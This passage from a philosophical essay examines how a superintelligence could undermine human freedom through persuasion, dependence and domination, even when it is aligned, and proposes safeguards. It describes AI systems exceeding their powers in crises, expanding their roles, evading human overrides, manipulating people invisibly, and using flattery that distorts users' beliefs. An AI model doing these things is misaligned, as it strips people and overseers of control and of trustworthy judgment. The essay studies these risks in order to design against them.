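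Laukkonen and colleagues use a good doctor or lawyer as the model for what they call scaffolded autonomy. A client wants her lawyer to do more than carry out instructions, because she benefits from the lawyer's better knowledge and judgement, but she keeps the final choice. People could choose a system that does as they say or one that holds them to their long-term aims. For instance, an assistant with a long memory might put a user's lasting projects ahead of her impulsive requests.

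This is how Laukkonen and colleagues separate guidance that people authorise from guidance that others impose on them. If Carla tells the system that she wants to save for a house and asks it to remind her when she bets, the reminder serves her own goal. If its makers decide that nobody should gamble and have it quietly hide betting sites from her, they impose their own goal on her. The two could look identical on her screen, so she would need to see who had asked for each. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge they have not settled the hardest case, in which the AI's view of a person's long-term good sharply contradicts what she says she wants.

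The comparison with lawyers is imperfect because a client sees her lawyer only a few times a year and can get a second opinion from one who trained elsewhere. If a single superintelligence advised everyone, no second opinion of comparable quality would exist, and people's final choice might become a formality.

Developers of current models have already had to take a position on user autonomy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If it disagrees with how a programmer wants to fix a bug, it can say so, but it should then try to fix the bug her way. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example,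 someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her programming.

They also want Claude to be more careful about instructions that loosen its usual behaviour than about ones that make it more cautious. In Carla's case, this would make a lock easy to set and harder to remove.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. So a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the business. Users can change most of the rules about style and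 manner, which are defaults, but some, such as objectivity, change only on explicit instruction, so that they don't drift unnoticed. It would be sensible to require explicit instructions for changes to a superintelligence's defaults too.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

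Both companies wrote for models that make mistakes and often have little information about the person they are talking to, so some of the restraint they ask for would be unnecessary in a superintelligence. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make, and that people need public rules they can debate and revise. Those arguments would apply however capable the system became.

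### When the adviser can persuade almost anyone

A person's agreement means much less if the system could have talked her into it anyway. This weakens the case for relying on consent, which otherwise seems to solve most of these problems by letting the system do for each person whatever she had agreed to.

People's consent is normally evidence that an arrangement suits them, but it is very weak evidence when an adviser can get almost everyone to agree whether or not it suits them. Suppose there is an even chance that a managed budget would suit Carla. When a friend suggests one, people in her position say yes 80% of the time if it would suit them and 20% of the time if it wouldn't, so her yes raises the chance that it suits her to 80%. When a superintelligence suggests one, using every argument it has, they say yes 99% of the time if it would suit them and 98% of the time if it wouldn't,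 so her yes raises the chance only to about 50.3%.

An aligned system would propose the budget only if it suited her, so we might not need her consent as evidence that it does. But consent is also supposed to make the arrangement her own. If the system would have found a better argument whenever she hesitated, she would have ended up with the managed budget whatever she first thought of it. Her decision would have no more effect on the outcome than Fred's choice of box did after someone moved the diamond.

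London and Heidari's conditions don't prevent this. They treat a person's values as fixed in their model and leave changes in values to later work. A system that could alter what Carla cared about could satisfy their first condition by teaching her to want what it had already planned for her.

A designer could restrict how the system asks for consent. Forbidding it to change anyone's mind would be too strict, because any true and relevant fact may do that. The system could offer every form of guidance on standard published terms, rather than in a pitch written for Carla. It could explain the terms once and, if she said no, drop the subject until she raised it or the facts changed. This would apply Yudkowsky's rule about friends to the system, although his reasons for it would no longer apply. Consent would expire after a set time, and the system would never try to persuade anyone to renew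 it or to give the system a larger role.

These restrictions matter most for the stronger steps. If Carla asks a question, she consents by asking, and little can go wrong. Before letting the system lock her account for a month, she should have read the standard terms while calm. If she wants to hand over all her decisions for good, her consent should not be enough, because she could not withdraw it later.

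Some gamblers would turn down a lock that they would have accepted if the system had offered it more persuasively, and a few of them would lose everything. Friends and relatives could still try to persuade them, because they have only ordinary powers of persuasion, and Carla is used to saying no to her sister. But if her sister asked the system to write her speech, the system would again be persuading Carla, this time through her sister.

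## Preventing domination by a benevolent provider

Even if the system kept to all these limits and never steered anyone, people might still be unfree, because they could live as they liked only while the system, or whoever controls it, let them. This objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy.

### The kindly master

In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk, the philosopher describes a slave whose master is kind and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does what he wants almost all the time. The Romans still didn't call such a slave free, because he acted only with his master's permission. His condition is domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it.

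The rival view is that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some odd results of this view. A slave would become freer as he got better at pleasing his master. A colony that its rulers mostly ignored would lose freedom if it won independence and elected a more active government. American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could bring in such taxes whenever it wished.

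Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. By that standard, people living under an aligned superintelligence would be almost perfectly free. According to Goldwater, Pettit holds that the link between having a master and being unfree is conceptual, so it doesn't depend on probabilities. For someone who cares only about what will happen to her, Carter and Kramer seem to be right. But the probability of interference stays low only if the system stays as it is, and people with no control over the system can't ensure that.

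Domination can also change how people behave. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave adapts his behavior to his master's wishes because he expects trouble if he doesn't, so the master controls him without doing anything. Ana might keep quiet about an unfair income rule because the system pays for her wheelchair. The system would never punish her, but she might not be sure enough of that to risk speaking up.

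The republican remedy for a master's power is, in the encyclopedia's words, "to render him less of a master" rather than to improve him. Alignment improves the master, so it doesn't provide this remedy, which requires limiting the system's power or people's dependence on it. *Preserving Republican Freedom* accepts that some powers to interfere will remain, and asks for protections that make non-interference as probable as possible in every scenario where someone has such a power. A designer following this approach would choose safeguards that would still work if the system's goals changed.

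Republican theorists disagree about when a power counts as checked. On one account, effective, publicly known rules must control the power, and would still control it if circumstances changed. On the other, the people affected must control it themselves. Pettit illustrates this second kind of control with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob doesn't dominate her, because he holds the key on her terms. Carla's betting lock works the same way.

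An aligned system that reliably followed public rules might pass the first test even if nobody could ever change the rules, but it would fail the second. The second test is the better guide here because people's needs will change, and permanent rules would bind them to the decisions of whoever wrote the rules.

### Gifts and entitlements

Republicans worry that charity, like a kind master, leaves people dependent on someone else's goodwill. People who can't meet their basic needs may have to please a donor or put up with a bullying employer. Public provision helps, but officials who decide who qualifies have power too, so some republicans favour an unconditional basic income. Pettit (2007), in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, adds that if everyone has a right to the income, those who live on it needn't claim it as a separate class that depends on others' goodwill.

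The table shows what the difference would mean for Ana.

| | Revocable gift | Enforceable entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Why she gets an income | The provider chooses to pay her | A published law gives everyone the same amount |
| If the payments stop | She can ask for them back | She can go to court and get an order to pay |
| If she criticises the provider | She has to hope it doesn't mind | Her claim stays the same |
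| Who can change the amount | The provider | Citizens, after notice and a vote |

If a superintelligence also ran the courts and the police, the entitlement could become a gift again, because Ana would be suing the provider before its own judge, and only its own officers could enforce the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman tradition distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties. A company whose system supplied incomes, courts and security would combine the two kinds of domination.

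An entitlement is enforceable only if someone other than the provider can make the provider deliver it. Human judges could control a reserve for this purpose. Money would not be enough if the superintelligence produced everything that money could buy, so the reserve would have to include food, medicine, energy and machines that people could run on their own.

### Institutions that no longer need people

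Governments have never been as powerful as Ana's provider, partly because they needed their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is the main reason institutions have served people tolerably well. States depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, so they had reasons to educate them and give them a say. Even dictators needed soldiers who would obey. The economy also depended on people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending.

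Machines could end firms' and states' dependence on people without any AI seizing power. Firms would replace workers because machines were cheaper, and states would replace officials because machines were quicker. People would still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

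People could lose leverage over a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people, and a quarter of them refuse to pay. It loses 20% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If ordinary people supply only 5% of its revenue and the rest comes from machines, the same refusal costs it 1.25%.

Sharing out the machines' profits would keep people fed but could make the imbalance worse, because citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by relying even more on a government that had less and less reason to serve them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to get land,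 energy or food. A society with generous incomes could be relatively disempowered for a long time without much complaint.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair objection to them as forecasts, but it matters less if we suppose that a superintelligence already exists.

### Who can change the system

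Alignment does remove part of this worry. A rentier state neglects its citizens because it doesn't need them, but an aligned system would look after people even if it didn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, since each could faithfully do its job while the firms and states around it drifted away from serving people's interests. A single system that looked after society as a whole could notice this drift and correct it.

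But then everything would depend on that system's principles and on who could change them. Suppose a company's five directors can change the principles by majority vote. Any three of them could stop everyone's income, and people would be in the position of the American colonists, however decent the three were. Making the principles unchangeable would remove the directors' power but also make every mistake permanent. Letting all citizens change them together seems best, though minorities would then need protection from the majority.

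*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests an arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority only over a specified domain, such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve its role, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Despite these safeguards, the arrangement fails four of six standards for good government, including non-domination, because a formal right to override the system means little if people can't use it in practice.

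Legislators can check a central bank's inflation figures, question its governor and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, they might all fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge how well the system is doing. Rost suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can assess the results. Provision is easier to assess than guidance, since people can tell whether their income has arrived but would find it very hard to tell whether the system's advice about their marriage was right.

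Rost also describes how a limited role could grow even if no single step were undemocratic. Legislatures might hand over one task after another because the system did the last one well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. And since most problems overlap, it could usually find a reason why its own task required control of a related one.

Requiring an override to work even if the system resists may be too strict. Generals could overthrow most elected governments, which survive because the generals choose to obey. An aligned system that stopped when a court told it to would be doing much the same. But a general depends on soldiers who can refuse orders, whereas a superintelligence could act alone.

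### Evidence that people hand over their judgment

People must also be able to think for themselves to control a provider. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for chatbot conversations that could undermine this ability by distorting a user's beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgments, or leading her to act against her own values. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

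Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might severely distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

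Some users asked a chatbot for complete romantic messages, sent them word for word and came back for the next one. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. A few later regretted sending a message and said "it wasn't me". But users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to other conversations. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone could end up encouraging dependence.

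These figures mostly measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. They think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. They saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. The data came from one company's users, and the classifiers made mistakes. The rate of worrying conversations rose during 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

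The study's findings may not apply to an aligned superintelligence. Much of the distortion came from flattery and false confidence, which an aligned system would avoid. But people have more reason to hand over decisions when the adviser is better. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who follows good advice in line with her own values isn't disempowered, but she could still lose the ability to notice if the advice changed.

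Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) reach a stronger conclusion in an earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that even truthful systems that never coerce anyone, and aim only to do what people intend, will tend to reduce people's control over their future. Simpler intentions are easier to serve, and a system's recommendations help to form people's intentions. In their simulations, an AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

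Small effects can add up if they always point the same way. Suppose each recommendation raises the odds that Carla will choose a quiet evening by 0.1%. After 1,000 recommendations, the odds are about 2.7 times as high. At ten recommendations a day, the odds are about 38 times as high after a year.

Mitelut and colleagues studied simulated learners. Unlike those learners, people have friends, get bored and sometimes do the opposite of what they are told, so the study is better evidence that such a process is possible than that it is likely. Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of agency a separate objective and setting fixed limits on how far a system may influence values. Aiming to make people feel in control would be no better than aiming to make them feel free.

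### Provision that nobody sees

A designer might conclude that the system should talk to people as little as possible and work in the background. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests making a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral. It would take seriously the chance that it was wrong, try small steps before large ones, and seek others' approval before acting. One of his models is a Daoist superintelligence that would regard people much as a nature lover regards wild animals, and leave them alone.

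In the comments, Jared Harris welcomed the humility but distrusted the Daoism. Harris wrote that it could slide into "background, invisible manipulation" and quoted the saying that when the best leader's work is done, the people say they did it themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment added that someone who views people the way a nature lover views animals may feel free to manage them.

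This is a serious problem for provision without guidance. Ben can argue with an adviser who openly tells him to leave his order, but if a silent provider put the new railway next to the monastery, he would blame the planners. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting a person's options as interference, and says that controlling the agenda may be enough to remove one. If the system drew up three possible routes and left out the one that spared the monastery, a free vote among the three would not protect Ben. He might never learn of the fourth, which is the unnoticed loss of choice that Price and Vold feared.

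An aligned superintelligence should say little about how people ought to live but disclose its own actions in detail. It could publish every proposal it rejected, along with its reasons and who would have benefited. Nobody would read all of this, so someone would have to summarise it. But if people chose entries at random and investigated them thoroughly, the system could not predict which ones would go unread. If one in 1,000 entries were bad, an investigation of 1,000 random entries would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, provided that the investigators could recognise it.

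### What the remedies would cost

No single remedy deals with all of these dangers, and each has a price.

| Remedy | What it would do | What it would cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own the machines | Gives them an income that isn't a grant | Owners couldn't be free to sell everything | The assets could lose their value |
| Public rules | Let people plan, and notice breaches | Less help fitted to the individual | Whoever writes the rules could rewrite them |
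| Contestation | Lets people challenge decisions and get them reversed | Delay, and some mistaken reversals | Judges might need the system to explain the case |
| Several providers | Gives people somewhere else to go | Duplication and rivalry | The providers could cooperate or share a flaw |
| Retained human skills | Let people keep essential services going | Years of training for work that machines do better | Too few people might volunteer |
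| A right to amend or end the arrangement | Gives people the last word | They could throw away something good | They might depend on it too much to use the right |

Ownership protects people's power less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. If an estate makes up 1% of an economy and everything else grows a hundredfold, its share falls to about 0.01%. People would therefore need a share in whatever the machines produce, including things nobody has invented yet, and not just in today's companies. Even then, they would depend on courts to protect that share.

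Public rules are more useful when people can contest them. Pettit favours a democracy in which officials must give reasons, everyone has an equal chance to object, and an impartial body hears the objections. When Pettit began teaching in America and found how much power professors had over grades, students were told they could always ask for an independent examiner. A superintelligence's decisions would need independent review too. Human judges could consult a different system built by different people, but they would then depend on that system.

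Having several providers would let people leave one they disliked, and Schwitzgebel wants superintelligences with different views to take part in one another's decisions. But having several would also bring back competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that restrictions on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, and that the incentive to get around them grows with the loss. A provider that waited for human judges might lose customers or territory to one that didn't. A single provider would have no rival to keep up with, but people who disliked it would have no alternative. It seems better to accept some rivalry and hold all providers to the same rules on waiting for judges, which would require agreement between countries.

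People needn't keep every skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone with GPS, who can forget how to navigate by the stars without becoming less able to live by her values. But if everyone forgets, everyone depends on whoever runs the satellites. Perhaps one person in 200 could learn to run the water supply, hospitals, power stations and courts without the superintelligence, and practise for a few weeks each year. In a country of ten million, that would be 50,000 people. Most of them would find the exercise pointless, as people often do with fire drills.

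### The right to end it

The provider is people's master unless they can end the arrangement, but ending it may destroy the conditions that keep them free. A majority might switch off the system because it had lost patience with Ana's ramps or Dina's right to learn about the outside world, and even a well-intentioned vote could close the hospitals. People would also be too frightened to vote against the system if all their food came from it, so they would need the reserves and the trained volunteers to use their right to end the arrangement.

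Delay would reduce the risk of a rash decision. Suppose people vote every five years on whether to continue the arrangement, and each time there is a 5% chance that they end it in a passing panic. Over fifty years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40%. If ending it required a second vote a year later, and a panic one year did not make another more likely the next, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. But if the system had gone wrong, people would have to live under it for another year.

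A designer could deal with this by letting people quickly stop the system from interfering in their lives, while making its provision slow to end. A human court might be able to suspend the system's power to freeze accounts or detain people within an hour, with human police taking over. Incomes and hospitals would continue for at least two years after a final vote to end them. Powers over people could lapse every few years unless voters renewed them, but incomes should not, since a failure to agree would leave people with nothing. Voters could replace the provider by an ordinary majority, but would need much wider agreement to have no provider at all. Human courts would continue to protect basic liberties whatever voters chose.

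This would not protect Dina if the human courts were weak or shared her elders' views. No arrangement can both let people dismiss their guardian and guarantee that they will treat one another well afterwards. The campaign before the vote would also be difficult, because people would want to know what would happen if they ended the arrangement, and the adviser they were thinking of dismissing would be the one best able to tell them.
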